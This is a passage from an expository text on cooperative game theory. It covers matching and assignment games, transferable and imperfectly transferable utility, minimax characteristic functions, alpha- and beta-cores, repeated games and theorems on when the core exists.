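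One of their examples has three men, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and three women, $A$, $B$ and $C$. To compare it with a TU game, let a first choice be worth 3, a second choice 2 and a third choice 1, and let staying single be worth 0. Each cell gives the man's payoff and then the woman's:

| | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| $\beta$ | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
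| $\gamma$ | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |

In the NTU form, $V(\{\alpha, A\})$ consists of the point (3, 1) and every point that gives neither of them more. Its graph has a square corner because $\alpha$ cannot give up anything to make $A$ better off. Three of the six possible sets of marriages are stable: the one that gives every man his first choice, the one that gives every woman hers, and the one that gives everybody a second choice. The other three are unstable. For instance, if $\alpha$ marries $A$, $\beta$ marries $C$ and $\gamma$ marries $B$, then $\gamma$ and $A$ each have their third choice but rank each other second, so they would leave their partners for each other.

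*The Assignment Game I* (Shapley and Shubik, 1971) studies the same kind of problem with money. Its main example is a housing market where each seller has one house and each buyer wants one, but it also describes a version with men and women and refers to Gale and Shapley. Each possible pair $ij$ has a single number $a_{ij}$, the profit the two can make together. Larger coalitions can do no better than split into pairs and pool the profits, so $v(S)$ is the largest total the members of $S$ can make by pairing off. An outcome is in the core if partners divide exactly $a_{ij}$ between them and no man and woman who are not partners could make more together than their current combined payoff.

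Suppose the payoffs in the table are sums of money, which the six people can pass to one another. Every possible couple is then worth 4, as either $3+1$ or $2+2$, so the total is 12 whoever marries whom. In the core, any man and any woman must together get at least 4, whether or not they are partners. Since the total is only 12, they must get exactly 4. All three men therefore get the same amount $t$ and all three women get $4-t$, where $t$ can be anything from 0 to 4.

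Suitable payments can now make any of the six sets of marriages stable. In the unstable example above, $\alpha$ can pay $A$ one unit and $B$ can pay $\gamma$ one unit. Everyone then has 2, and $\gamma$ and $A$ would gain nothing by leaving together. Without money, the only stable values of $t$ were 1, 2 and 3, and each required a particular set of marriages.

The two models also have much in common. Shapley and Shubik proved that the core of an assignment game is never empty. Solymosi (2023), in *Sensitivity of fair prices in assignment market*, notes that the core has one point that is best for all buyers at once and worst for all sellers. Gale and Shapley had found a similar pattern in marriages. When the men propose, the procedure gives every man the best wife he could have in any stable arrangement, and when the women propose, it does the same for them. In the housing market, each point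 in the core corresponds to a list of house prices. Shapley and Shubik allow payments to third parties, but nobody makes any in the core, so money changes hands only to pay for houses.

### When transfers are possible but costly

Transfers can also change who marries whom. Legros and Newman (2002), in *Beauty Is a Beast, Frog Is a Prince*, adapt an example from Gary Becker with one "high" and one "low" type of each sex. Two low types produce 4 together, a mixed couple produces 7, and two high types produce 9. Two mixed couples therefore produce 14, whereas a high couple and a low couple produce 13. With transferable utility, the mixed couples form, because a stable outcome maximises the total. If every couple must share equally, a high type gets 4.5 with another high type and 3.5 in a mixed couple, so the high types marry each other and the total falls to 13.

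Real couples are often somewhere in between. Suppose that low types can compensate their partners, perhaps by doing favours, but that a favour that lowers the giver's payoff by 1 raises the recipient's by only $\beta$. To attract a high type, a low type must raise the partner's payoff from 3.5 to 4.5. This leaves the low type with $3.5 - 1/\beta$, compared with 2 in a low couple. Legros and Newman say that mixed couples form when $\beta$ is above some cut-off, but they do not give its value. The cut-off is $2/3$, since $3.5 - 1/\beta$ exceeds 2 only if $\beta > 2/3$.

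Who can make the transfers also matters. If only high types can compensate a partner, a high type never gets more than 3.5 in a mixed couple, so the high types still marry each other. The general result in the version published in 2007 therefore depends on how both a couple's total and the ease of transferring utility vary with the partners' types.

Economists call such cases imperfectly transferable utility. The simplest kind starts from an outcome that gives partner 1 a payoff of $f$ and partner 2 a payoff of $g$, and lets either of them transfer utility at the rate $\beta$. If partner 2 ends up with $v$, the most that partner 1 can have is

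$$\varphi(v) = \begin{cases} f + \beta\,(g - v) & \text{if } v \le g,\\[2pt] f - (v - g)/\beta & \text{if } v \ge g. \end{cases}$$

When $\beta = 1$, both lines become $f + g - v$, which is transferable utility. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the boundary approaches the square corner of Gale and Shapley's marriage model. The emissions example lies in between, with $f = g = 0$ and $\beta = 2/3$ until one firm gets 2. When firm 2 lets firm 1 emit a unit, firm 2 loses 3 and firm 1 gains 2, so permission to emit transfers utility between the firms, but a third of it is lost in each transfer.

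Taxes have a similar effect. If an employer pays 100 dollars and the worker keeps 70, the pair can still bargain over the wage, but a higher wage leaves them with less in total. *Costly Concessions* (2023) develops an empirical framework for matching under these conditions and lists theoretical work going back to 1981, including Jaffe and Kominers's study of taxed matching markets.

The rate need not be constant either. Legros and Newman consider couples who share an uncertain income and are both risk-averse. The expected utility one partner gives up to raise the other's a little then depends on how much each already has, so the boundary of $V(S)$ is a curve.

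## What total can a coalition guarantee against hostile outsiders?

To turn the contest between a coalition $S$ and its outsiders into a zero-sum game, von Neumann and Morgenstern pay the coalition its members' total payoff and pay the opponent minus that total. This throws away the outsiders' real payoffs and gives them a single aim, to keep the total of $S$ as low as possible. Each side can use any combination of its members' strategies, and $v(S)$ is the value of the game, the expected total that the coalition can guarantee and the opponent can hold it to:

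$$v(S) = \max_{\sigma_S}\ \min_{\sigma_{N\setminus S}}\ \sum_{i\in S} u_i(\sigma_S,\sigma_{N\setminus S}),$$

where $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_{N\setminus S}$ are correlated strategies of the two sides. For the grand coalition, $v(N)$ is simply the largest total that all the players can reach.

The members can aim for the best total because side payments can compensate anyone who loses by the joint plan.

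### Why it does not matter who moves first

Read from left to right, the formula has the coalition commit itself before the outsiders reply. That looks like a handicap, and without randomisation it is one. Suppose that the coalition and the outsiders have two joint strategies each, and that the coalition's total is as follows:

| | Outsiders choose left | Outsiders choose right |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition chooses top | 5 | 0 |
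| Coalition chooses bottom | 1 | 4 |

If the coalition moves first, the outsiders answer top with right and bottom with left, so it chooses bottom and gets 1. If the outsiders move first, the coalition can get 5 against left and 4 against right, so the outsiders choose right and the coalition gets 4.

If both sides can randomise, the coalition can play top with probability 3/8 and bottom with probability 5/8. Its expected total is then $\tfrac38\cdot5+\tfrac58\cdot1=2.5$ against left and $\tfrac38\cdot0+\tfrac58\cdot4=2.5$ against right. If the outsiders toss a fair coin between left and right, the coalition expects 2.5 from either row. The coalition can therefore guarantee an expected total of 2.5, and the outsiders can hold it to that, whichever side commits first.

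Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees such a number for every finite table:

$$\max_{\sigma_S}\min_{\sigma_{N\setminus S}} u_S = \min_{\sigma_{N\setminus S}}\max_{\sigma_S} u_S,$$

where $u_S$ is the coalition's expected total. The alpha and beta methods, which differ only in who commits first, therefore give the same worth. The result was not obvious at the time. According to Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, the French mathematician Émile Borel had seen the importance of randomised strategies, tried to prove the equality, failed, and came to doubt it. Von Neumann proved it in 1928.

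In the theorem, the second mover may know the first mover's probabilities but not the result of the draw. If the outsiders can see whether the coalition has drawn top or bottom before they act, randomising doesn't help the coalition, and its guarantee falls back to 1.

The members must also be able to randomise jointly. Suppose that two members and one outsider each choose heads or tails, and that the pair earns 1 if its members match each other and differ from the outsider, and 0 otherwise. With one shared coin, the pair always matches and expects 1/2 whatever the outsider does. With separate coins, it can guarantee only 1/4, but it can still expect at least 1/2 if the outsider commits to a strategy first, so the two sides of the equation differ and the order of moves matters again.

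### Computing the worths

Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under constraints that are themselves weighted sums, finds each worth. Let $a_{rc}$ be the coalition's total when it plays row $r$ and the outsiders play column $c$. The coalition chooses a probability $p_r$ for each row, and a number $t$, to

$$\text{maximise } t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r p_r a_{rc}\ge t \text{ for every column } c,\quad \sum_r p_r=1,\quad p_r\ge 0.$$

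The constraints ensure that the coalition's expected total is at least $t$ against every column. Checking single columns is enough, because any random choice by the outsiders gives a weighted average of the column results.

Forgó's example is a penalty kick in football, with invented but plausible numbers for the goals scored in ten attempts:

| | Keeper goes right | Keeper stays in the middle | Keeper goes left |
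|---|---|---|---|
| Kick right | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Kick to the middle | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Kick left | 9 | 8 | 5 |

A kicker who always shoots the same way can guarantee 5 goals in 10, while a keeper who always stays in the middle concedes at most 8. The kicker's linear program has three constraints, one for each column. The solution is to kick right and left with probability 5/12 each and to the middle with probability 1/6, which guarantees about 7.2 goals. The keeper can solve a matching program, which minimises the largest number of goals that any row yields. Linear programs come in such pairs, and both programs in a pair always have the same optimal value, so the theory of linear programming gives another proof of the minimax theorem.

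The number of programs grows quickly with the number of players. A game with $n$ players has $2^n-1$ nonempty coalitions, so there are seven worths to compute for three players, 1,023 for ten, and more than a million for twenty. The tables grow too. With twenty players and three strategies each, every coalition's table has $3^{20}$ entries, about 3.5 billion. Symmetry can reduce the work, as in the emissions game, where only the size of a coalition matters.

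### The emissions game

Hostile outsiders emit two units each, and the coalition then does the best it can for itself:

| Coalition | Outsiders' emissions | Its own best choice | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 4 units | Emit one unit | $5-3-12=-10$ |
| Two firms | 2 units | Emit nothing | $0-12=-12$ |
| All three firms | none | Emit nothing | $0$ |

A pair emits nothing because one unit would earn the emitting firm 5 but cost the pair 6. Neither side's best choice depends on what the other does, so randomisation and the order of moves make no difference here.

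Gromova, Marova and Gromov (2019), in *A substitute for the classical Neumann–Morgenstern characteristic function in cooperative differential games*, describe a variant with fewer decisions to optimise. The members of $S$ keep to the strategies that are best for the grand coalition, and only the outsiders optimise, again choosing strategies that harm $S$ the most. In the emissions game, a single firm would keep emitting nothing and get −12, while a pair would still get −12. The variant's value never exceeds $v(S)$, because the coalition cannot change its strategies to defend itself.

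### Why merging never hurts

The worths in the table are superadditive because $-12$ is more than $-10-10$, and $0$ is more than $-10-12$. The construction gives superadditive worths for every game to which it applies.

To prove it, take two coalitions $S$ and $T$ with no members in common. Let $\sigma_S$ be a correlated strategy that guarantees $v(S)$, and let $\sigma_T$ be one that guarantees $v(T)$. If the coalitions merge, they can keep using these strategies, randomizing independently. Whatever the remaining outsiders do, their choice combined with $\sigma_T$ is a joint strategy of the players outside $S$, and $\sigma_S$ guarantees $v(S)$ against every such strategy. So $S$ gets at least $v(S)$, and by the same argument $T$ gets at least $v(T)$. The merged coalition can therefore guarantee at least $v(S)+v(T)$, and its best strategy may guarantee more.

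Superadditivity holds here even if each group's payoff depends on what the other does. $v(S)$ is already calculated on the assumption that the members of $T$ act against $S$, so whatever they do after the two groups join, $S$ can still guarantee itself at least $v(S)$.

### When a coalition cannot randomise

Carpente, Garcia-Jurado and colleagues (2003), in *Values for Strategic Games in Which Players Cooperate*, regard joint randomisation as a very strong assumption. It requires members to be able to draw lots over complete joint plans and to care only about expected payoffs. Where that is implausible, Carpente and colleagues propose using the lower value, which is the most the coalition can guarantee by committing to one joint plan without randomising. In the two-by-two example above, the lower value is 1 rather than 2.5.

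In one of their examples, three players each choose $\alpha$ or $\beta$. Everybody gets 1 if an even number of players choose $\beta$, and 0 otherwise. A player who tosses a coin makes the number even half the time, whatever the others do, so the original construction gives a single player 1/2. A pair can do the same and has an expected total of 1. If a single player or a pair must commit openly, the outsiders can always make the number odd, so the lower value is 0. The grand coalition is worth 3 under both methods.

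The lower value is also superadditive, by much the same proof. It is never more than $v(S)$, which is never more than the upper value, the amount the coalition gets if the outsiders must commit first. In a follow-up, Carpente, Casas-Mendez and colleagues (2005) assign each coalition the interval between the lower and upper values. In the two-by-two example, the interval runs from 1 to 4, which fairly describes what an analyst knows if nobody can randomise and the order of moves is unclear.

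### Conditions that single out each method

Carpente and colleagues also ask which general principles lead to each method. They consider every possible rule that turns finite strategic games into characteristic functions, and they prove that von Neumann and Morgenstern's rule is the only one that meets five conditions:

- **Individual objectivity.** If a player gets the same payoff $c$ whatever anybody does, that player's worth is $c$.
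- **Monotonicity.** If a player's payoff rises or stays the same in every outcome, that player's worth does not fall.
- **Irrelevance of dominated strategies.** A player's worth does not change if the player loses a strategy that is never better than some random mixture of his or her other strategies.
- **Irrelevance of dominated threats.** A player's worth does not change if somebody else loses a strategy that never hurts the player more than some mixture of that person's other strategies does.
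- **Merge invariance.** A coalition's worth stays the same if a single player with the same joint strategies and the total payoff takes its place.

Merge invariance reduces every coalition to a single player, and the other conditions then determine its worth. In the two-by-two example, adding a third row that pays the coalition 2.5 against both columns does not change the worth, because the 3/8–5/8 mixture of the original rows already achieves this. By monotonicity, lowering every entry above 2.5 to 2.5 cannot raise the worth. The new row is now at least as good as the others in both columns, so deleting the original rows does not change the worth. The two columns are then identical, so deleting one does not change it either. The single remaining outcome pays 2.5, so the worth in the original game is at least 2.5. Adding a column of 2.5s and raising the lower entries to 2.5 proves in the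 same way that it is at most 2.5.

The lower value also satisfies objectivity, monotonicity and merge invariance, but it needs different versions of the other two conditions. A player may now lose a strategy only if a single other strategy, rather than a mixture, is always at least as good. In the two-by-two example, adding a row (3, 2) raises the lower value from 1 to 2, even though that row is the average of the other two. Removing it would therefore reduce what the coalition can guarantee.

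The condition on threats becomes stronger. An outsider may lose a strategy whenever another would hurt the coalition at least as much, even if that other strategy varies from case to case. Suppose the coalition chooses between two rows of payoffs to itself, (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), and the outsiders choose the column. Outsiders who see the coalition's choice never need the third column, because they can always hold the coalition to 0. Outsiders who cannot see the choice do need it, because it limits the coalition to 1, when the coalition could otherwise guarantee an expected payoff of 1.5.

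For an analyst who has already decided to measure what a coalition can guarantee, these theorems show that the choice between the two methods depends on whether the players can randomise. They give weaker support for assuming that outsiders are hostile. None of the five conditions depends on the outsiders' payoffs, and the condition on threats ranks outsiders' possible actions only by the harm they do to the coalition. An analyst who thinks that outsiders avoid threats that would hurt themselves has no reason to accept that condition.

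*On benefits of cooperation under strategic power* (Fiestras-Janeiro, García-Jurado and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to situations in which the players' strategies determine a TU game rather than a list of payoffs. It characterises a maximin procedure of the same kind for these situations.

### Games with a constant total

As in zero-sum games, outsiders who care only about their own total will do exactly what the construction assumes whenever all the players' payoffs add up to the same number $c$ in every outcome. The minimax theorem then gives

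$$v(N\setminus S)=\max_{\sigma_{N\setminus S}}\min_{\sigma_S}\,(c-u_S)=c-\min_{\sigma_{N\setminus S}}\max_{\sigma_S}u_S=c-v(S).$$

In a constant-sum game, the worths of a coalition and its outsiders add up to $v(N)$. In the emissions game, firm 1 can guarantee −10 and the other two firms together can guarantee −12, for a total of −22, but all three firms together can get 0.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern extended their theory to such games by adding a fictitious player, who makes no choices and receives minus the total of everyone else's payoffs, so that all the payoffs sum to zero as the earlier theory requires. Firms 1 and 2 then face firm 3 and the fictitious player, who together receive minus the total of firms 1 and 2. Firm 3 does best for this imaginary partnership by emitting two units, even though a different choice would give firm 3 itself a higher payoff.

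*The Power of a Coalition* makes every game constant-sum in a different way, by replacing $v(S)$ with a measure of power based on the players' bargaining abilities, moral codes and expectations. The strategic game contains none of this information, so the analyst has to get it elsewhere.

When the total payoff is constant, outsiders who maximize their own total also minimize the coalition's, but this can happen even when the total varies. In an example from Kaneko and Wooders, three voters choose by majority vote between $x$, which pays them 10, 10 and 0, and $y$, which pays them 0, 0 and 15. The total is 20 under $x$ and 15 under $y$. Any two voters get their highest total from the option that hurts the third most, which is $x$ for voters 1 and 2 and $y$ for either pair that includes voter 3. A single outsider cannot change the outcome. Each coalition's worth is therefore the same whether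 outsiders try to hurt it or maximize their own total.

At the other extreme, all three players in the even-number game always receive the same payoff, so outsiders who hold player 1 to 1/2 also get only 1/2 themselves, when everyone could have had 1. In such games, $v(S)$ is only a lower bound on what the coalition can expect.

### A guarantee, not a forecast

Forgó uses "security level" to mean what a player can guarantee whatever the other side does, and $v(S)$ is the security level of a coalition. The best defence of this construction is that a coalition can calculate $v(S)$ without knowing what the outsiders want, whether they are rational or what they will do.

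Gromova and colleagues go further and compare a characteristic function to the score table of a tournament in which each coalition plays against its complement under fixed rules. These matches never take place, so in principle the exact rules matter little. The emissions game fits this description. Firm 2 emits two units in the contest that determines firm 1's worth but only one in the contest that determines firm 2's, and no single combination of emissions gives all three firms −10.

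Even so, they concede that critics have a point in doubting that outsiders would act only to harm a coalition. Anyone who uses the numbers to measure a coalition's power would want them to come from a realistic scenario. The same difficulty arises with the core, which treats $v(S)$ as what the members of $S$ would get if they left. Suppose that no firm emits anything and firm 1 pays each of the others 5, for payoffs of $(-10, 5, 5)$. This division is in the core because firm 1 can guarantee no more than −10 by itself. Yet if there were no agreement and each firm followed its own interest, firm 1 would get −4.

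## What can a coalition guarantee without side payments?

When members cannot pay one another, a joint plan with a high total does not help a member who does badly under it. The coalition's guarantee is therefore a list of payoffs, one for each member, rather than a sum. The order in which the coalition and the other players move then matters, although it makes no difference to the guaranteed total if both sides can randomise. Aumann defined a separate notion of what a coalition can guarantee for each order.

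A coalition $S$ is alpha-effective for a payoff vector $x$ if it has a single correlated strategy that gives every member at least his or her payoff in $x$, whatever the outsiders do:

$$\exists\,\sigma_S\ \ \forall\,\sigma_{N\setminus S}:\quad u_i(\sigma_S,\sigma_{N\setminus S})\ge x_i\ \text{ for every } i\in S.$$

It is beta-effective for $x$ if it has a suitable reply to each thing the outsiders might do:

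$$\forall\,\sigma_{N\setminus S}\ \ \exists\,\sigma_S:\quad u_i(\sigma_S,\sigma_{N\setminus S})\ge x_i\ \text{ for every } i\in S.$$

The set $V_\alpha(S)$ contains the payoff vectors for which $S$ is α-effective, and $V_\beta(S)$ contains those for which it is β-effective. If a single strategy guarantees the members of $S$ their payoffs against every strategy of the other players, $S$ can also use it as a reply to any of those strategies, so $V_\beta(S)$ always includes $V_\alpha(S)$. As in the minimax theorem, the side that replies knows the probabilities in the other side's mixed strategy but not which pure strategy is drawn.

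### Aumann's example

In Aumann's example, players 1 and 2 together choose a row and player 3 chooses a column. Each cell gives the payoffs of players 1 and 2. Neither definition uses player 3's payoffs.

| | Player 3 chooses left | Player 3 chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Pair chooses top | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Pair chooses bottom | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |

Let the pair play top with probability $p$ and player 3 play left with probability $q$. Player 1's expected payoff is $pq-(1-p)(1-q)=p+q-1$, and player 2's is the opposite, $1-p-q$.

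The pair is beta-effective for (0, 0), because it can answer any $q$ with $p=1-q$, which gives both members exactly 0. It is not alpha-effective for (0, 0), because no single $p$ guarantees both members at least 0. If player 3 plays right, player 1 gets $p-1$, which is below 0 unless $p=1$. If player 3 plays left, player 2 gets $-p$, which is below 0 unless $p=0$. By committing to $p$, the pair can guarantee only $(p-1,-p)$, for example $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ when $p=\tfrac12$.

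Side payments remove the difference between $V_\alpha$ and $V_\beta$. The pair's total is 0 in every cell, so its worth is 0 whoever moves first, and the member who gets more can pay the other. The pair can then achieve any payoffs with $x_1+x_2\le 0$. Without payments, $V_\beta$ contains the vectors in which neither member gets more than 0, and $V_\alpha$ contains only those that also satisfy $x_1+x_2\le -1$.

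### Why the minimax theorem does not carry over

If a coalition cares about a single number and has a good reply to each outsider strategy, the minimax theorem implies that it has one strategy that is good against all of them. Without side payments, the theorem still applies to any weighted sum of the members' payoffs. In Aumann's example, playing top guarantees a weighted sum of at least 0 if player 1's payoff has the larger weight, and playing bottom does so if player 2's has the larger weight. But the strategy depends on the weights, and alpha-effectiveness requires one strategy that protects both members. The pair has no such strategy, because player 3 can hurt player 1 by going right or player 2 by going left.

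The two notions always agree for a single player, because that player's payoff is one number, and for the grand coalition, because it has no outsiders. They can therefore differ only in games with at least three players.

They also differ in how hard they are to check. For alpha, as for the total in games with payments, it is enough to test a strategy against each combination of the outsiders' actions, so linear programming can do the work and $V_\alpha(S)$ has flat sides. For beta, the outsiders' random choices need separate checks. Aumann shows this by replacing the two 1s in the example with 0s:

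| | Player 3 chooses left | Player 3 chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Pair chooses top | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Pair chooses bottom | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |

Against left the pair can play bottom, and against right it can play top, so either way both members get 0. But if player 3 tosses a coin, at least one of them must expect a loss. In general, the pair needs a $p$ with $(1-p)(1-q)\le -x_1$ and $pq\le -x_2$. For payoffs between −1 and 0, such a $p$ exists for every $q$ exactly when

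$$\sqrt{-x_1}+\sqrt{-x_2}\ \ge\ 1.$$

The boundary of $V_\beta$ is therefore a curve from $(-1, 0)$ to $(0, -1)$ that passes through $(-\tfrac14,-\tfrac14)$. The boundary of $V_\alpha$ is the straight line between the same endpoints, so its equal split is only $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$. With side payments, the pair can guarantee a total of $-\tfrac12$, and the beta curve touches the line of payoffs with that total at $(-\tfrac14,-\tfrac14)$.

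The emissions game has none of these complications. A hostile firm 3 emits two units, which costs firms 1 and 2 exactly 6 each, whatever they do. This shifts the pair's whole payoff set down by 6 for each member:

$$V_\alpha(\{1,2\})=V_\beta(\{1,2\})=\{x:\ x_1\le -4,\ x_2\le -4,\ 3x_1+2x_2\le -30,\ 2x_1+3x_2\le -30\}.$$

The point (0, 0) moves to (−6, −6), whose coordinates sum to the −12 that the pair can guarantee with payments. Alpha and beta coincide because the same action is worst for both members.

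### What happens when coalitions merge

For alpha, superadditivity holds for the same reason as in games with payments. Two disjoint coalitions $S$ and $T$ each have a strategy that protects their members whatever anyone else does, and they can still use both strategies after they merge.

Under beta, neither coalition has such a strategy. The right reply for each of $S$ and $T$ depends on what the other does, so there may be no pair of strategies in which both reply correctly. Superadditivity fails for this reason in matching pennies without randomisation. Player 1 can always match a choice that player 2 has already made, and player 2 can always mismatch player 1's. Each is therefore beta-effective for a payoff of 1, but they can't both get 1 because their payoffs sum to 0.

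Aumann shows that a consistent pair of replies always exists when players can randomise. Suppose the strategy of the remaining outsiders is fixed. Each strategy of $T$ has a set of replies by $S$ that give the members of $S$ what they need, and each strategy of $S$ has a similar set of replies by $T$. These sets are non-empty by the definition of beta, convex because mixing two good replies gives another good reply, and contain their boundaries. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also used to prove that Nash equilibria exist, then guarantees a pair of strategies that are good replies to each other, and the merged coalition can play that pair. In matching pennies, both players toss their coins, and each gets 0, the payoff for which randomised play makes them beta-effective.

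### Repetition and retaliation

The beta notion is closely connected to repeated play. Suppose the same players play a game infinitely many times, see what happened in each round, and care about their long-run average payoffs. Aumann calls this repeated game the supergame. A strong equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no coalition can deviate and make all its members better off while everyone else keeps to their strategies. Aumann proved that the payoffs in the strong equilibria of the supergame are exactly those in the beta-core of the original game, the core computed from $V_\beta$.

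Aumann (1960) gives a two-player example in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*. Player 1 can go right, which ends the round with payoffs (2, 1), or left, which lets player 2 choose between (6, 0) and (0, 6). In a single round, player 2 would choose (0, 6), so player 1 goes right. If the game repeats, they can agree that player 1 always goes left and player 2 alternates between the two outcomes, for an average of (3, 3). If player 2 starts taking 6 every time, player 1 can go right from then on, which leaves player 2 with 1 per round. Player 1 has no reason to break the agreement either, since going right yields only 2.

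In *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, Sorin (1992) outlines a two-part proof of the general result. The first part starts with a payoff vector in the beta-core, which the players agree to produce in every round. For each coalition that might deviate, the outsiders have a correlated strategy against which the coalition cannot give all its members more than they get under the agreement. After a deviation, the outsiders switch to that strategy permanently, so the deviators gain only briefly, which does not affect their long-run average payoffs.

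Suppose the vector is not in the beta-core. Then some coalition has, for each strategy the outsiders can use, a reply that gives all its members more than the vector does. Since an equilibrium holds the outsiders' strategies fixed, the coalition can work out from past play which probabilities they will use in the next round and choose its reply to them. By doing this in every round, it gains in the long run. The beta notion applies because the coalition can keep adapting to the outsiders as they punish it.

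In the emissions game, a firm that breaks an agreement to emit nothing gains 2 once. If the others then emit two units each forever, it never again gets more than −10. The same threat protects an unequal agreement in which only firm 1 emits, at one unit per round, and the payoffs are (2, −3, −3). If firms 2 and 3 broke this agreement, firm 1 could emit two units, and neither of them would ever get more than −4. The theorem requires only that outsiders be able to punish a deviation, whether or not they would want to when it happened.

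Long-run averages can fluctuate forever, so Aumann had to define when a coalition prefers one infinite sequence of payoffs to another. Under the most permissive definition, there must be a positive probability that every member's average is higher infinitely often. Under the strictest, every member's average must be certain to stay higher from some round onwards. The two definitions give different sets of strong equilibria but the same equilibrium payoffs, so the result holds under either.

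Repetition also restores a kind of minimax theorem. In Aumann's first example, the pair cannot guarantee (0, 0) in one round, but it can guarantee (0, 0) as a long-run average without knowing player 3's plans. It plays top whenever player 1's running total is 0 and bottom whenever that total is 1. Top adds 1 or 0, and bottom adds 0 or −1, so the total is always 0 or 1, and both members' averages tend to 0.

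A theorem in Blackwell's *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956) covers the general case. A player can steer the long-run average payoff vector into a closed convex set exactly when, for every strategy of the opponent in a single round, the player has a reply that puts the expected payoffs in that set. Aumann's *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games* (1959, reprinted 2025) already applied this theory to coalitions. Sorin reports that Jean-François Mertens later used Blackwell's theorem to show that a coalition can secure the same payoffs under beta in one round as under alpha in the supergame. Since superadditivity is easy to prove for alpha, it then follows for beta without a separate fixed-point argument.

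Aumann thought these properties might eventually make beta more significant, although alpha seemed more straightforward. Later researchers have mostly preferred alpha. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) calls the beta-core much less studied and arguably less natural. That judgement is fair for a coalition that must commit once and for all, but less convincing when the members can watch the outsiders and adjust.

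More recent work suggests that the repeated-game result also depends on what a deviating coalition can commit to. Ali and Liu, in *Conventions and Coalitions in Repeated Games*, assume that coalitions look ahead but have limited power to bind their members. If everyone can observe everything, very patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player strictly more than the others can hold that player to, so allowing joint deviations rules out no further outcomes. If members can make secret payments to one another, players can sustain only payoffs in the beta-core.

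### When the alpha-core exists

A coalition that can secure more under beta can also object to more agreements, so the beta-core is always part of the alpha-core. Either can be empty. Suppose that each of three players names one of the others, and that two players who name each other become partners:

| Partners | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
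| 3 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

If nobody has a partner, all three players get 0. An agreement that makes players 1 and 2 partners for certain fails because players 2 and 3 would leave it to get 3 and 2, respectively, and the other two partnerships fail for the same reason. Under any other agreement, including a lottery, every player expects less than 3. To keep a pair from leaving, the member who would get 2 in that partnership must therefore expect at least 2 under the agreement. Each player would get 2 in one of the three pairs, so the three expected payoffs would have to add up to at least 6, but the total never exceeds 5. The alpha-core is therefore empty, even though an outsider cannot harm a partnership.

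Uyanık (2016), in *Existence and Computation of Equilibria in Games and Economies*, states Herbert Scarf's 1971 theorem: the alpha-core is nonempty if each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set of strategies in finitely many dimensions, and if each payoff function is continuous and quasi-concave in all the players' strategies together. Quasi-concavity means that if two combinations of strategies each give a player at least $c$, so does any average of the two.

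The theorem works because players can average their strategies. Suppose each player in a three-player game has a target payoff, and each pair has a plan that guarantees both members their targets whatever the third player does. Let every player adopt the average of his or her parts in two plans. The result lies halfway between two combinations of strategies. In one, players 1 and 2 follow their plan while player 3 plays his part in the plan with player 2. In the other, players 1 and 3 follow their plan while player 2 plays her part in the plan with player 3. Player 1 gets at least the target payoff in both, because each plan works whatever the outsider does, and therefore also gets at least that much halfway between them. The same argument applies to players 2 and 3, so the grand coalition can give all three players their targets.

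Scarf's conditions would hold if firms in the emissions game could emit any amount from 0 to 2 and the benefit were linear between its three known values. The original game, with its three emission levels and lotteries, also has a nonempty alpha-core, but because its payoffs are additively separable, meaning that each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) proves that the alpha-core is nonempty whenever payoffs have this form.

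### Why the beta-core is more often empty

Scarf's averaging step needs a single plan that works against every strategy the players outside the coalition might choose, and beta-effectiveness does not guarantee one. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis (2025), in *Non-emptiness of the alpha-core*, credit Scarf with observing that games with empty beta-cores are easy to construct.

In a simple example, each of three neighbours has two baskets of apples and wants as many baskets as possible. Each may divide the first basket among all three neighbours but must divide the second between the other two, in any proportions. The three neighbours always end up with 6 baskets in total.

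Two neighbours who cooperate can keep their own four baskets between them. The third must give them one more, but can choose how to divide it between them. If the pair has to commit first, they can count only on their own baskets, which guarantees them two each. If they can see how the third neighbour divides the basket, they can adjust their own divisions and get 2.5 each.

The equal division (2, 2, 2) is in the alpha-core, since no pair can guarantee both members more than 2. The beta-core is empty. Each neighbour can secure one basket alone, so an agreement must give everybody at least 1. The two who get least then have at most 4 together, and each has less than 3. If they choose their actions after seeing the third neighbour's, they can get 5 together and divide it so that both gain. Scarf's conditions hold in this game, so they do not guarantee a nonempty beta-core.

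Side payments would not help the neighbours. They would make every pair worth 5 whichever side moved first, and three pairs cannot all have 5 when there are only six baskets. Uyanık reports a theorem by Zhao that gives sufficient conditions for a nonempty beta-core with payments. Payoffs must be continuous and concave, and the game must have what Zhao calls strong separability, meaning that the outsiders' action that most reduces a coalition's total payoff also most reduces each member's payoff. The emissions game has this property, but the basket game does not, because the third neighbour can deprive one member of the pair only by giving more to the other.

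Recent work has extended Scarf's theorem. Uyanık weakens the continuity condition, which matters for markets where a firm can win all the customers by charging a slightly lower price. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis allow players who cannot rank every pair of outcomes, and strategy spaces with infinitely many dimensions.

They also limit how outsiders can react. In their example, three traders each own one unit of a good, and each trader's payoff is their own consumption minus the larger of the other two's. Suppose trader 1 gets nothing and the others get 1.5 units each, so trader 1's payoff is −1.5. Trader 1 could leave and consume one unit. Under the usual alpha test, the outsiders can respond by consuming three units each, although only three units exist, so trader 1 would fear a payoff of −2 and stay.

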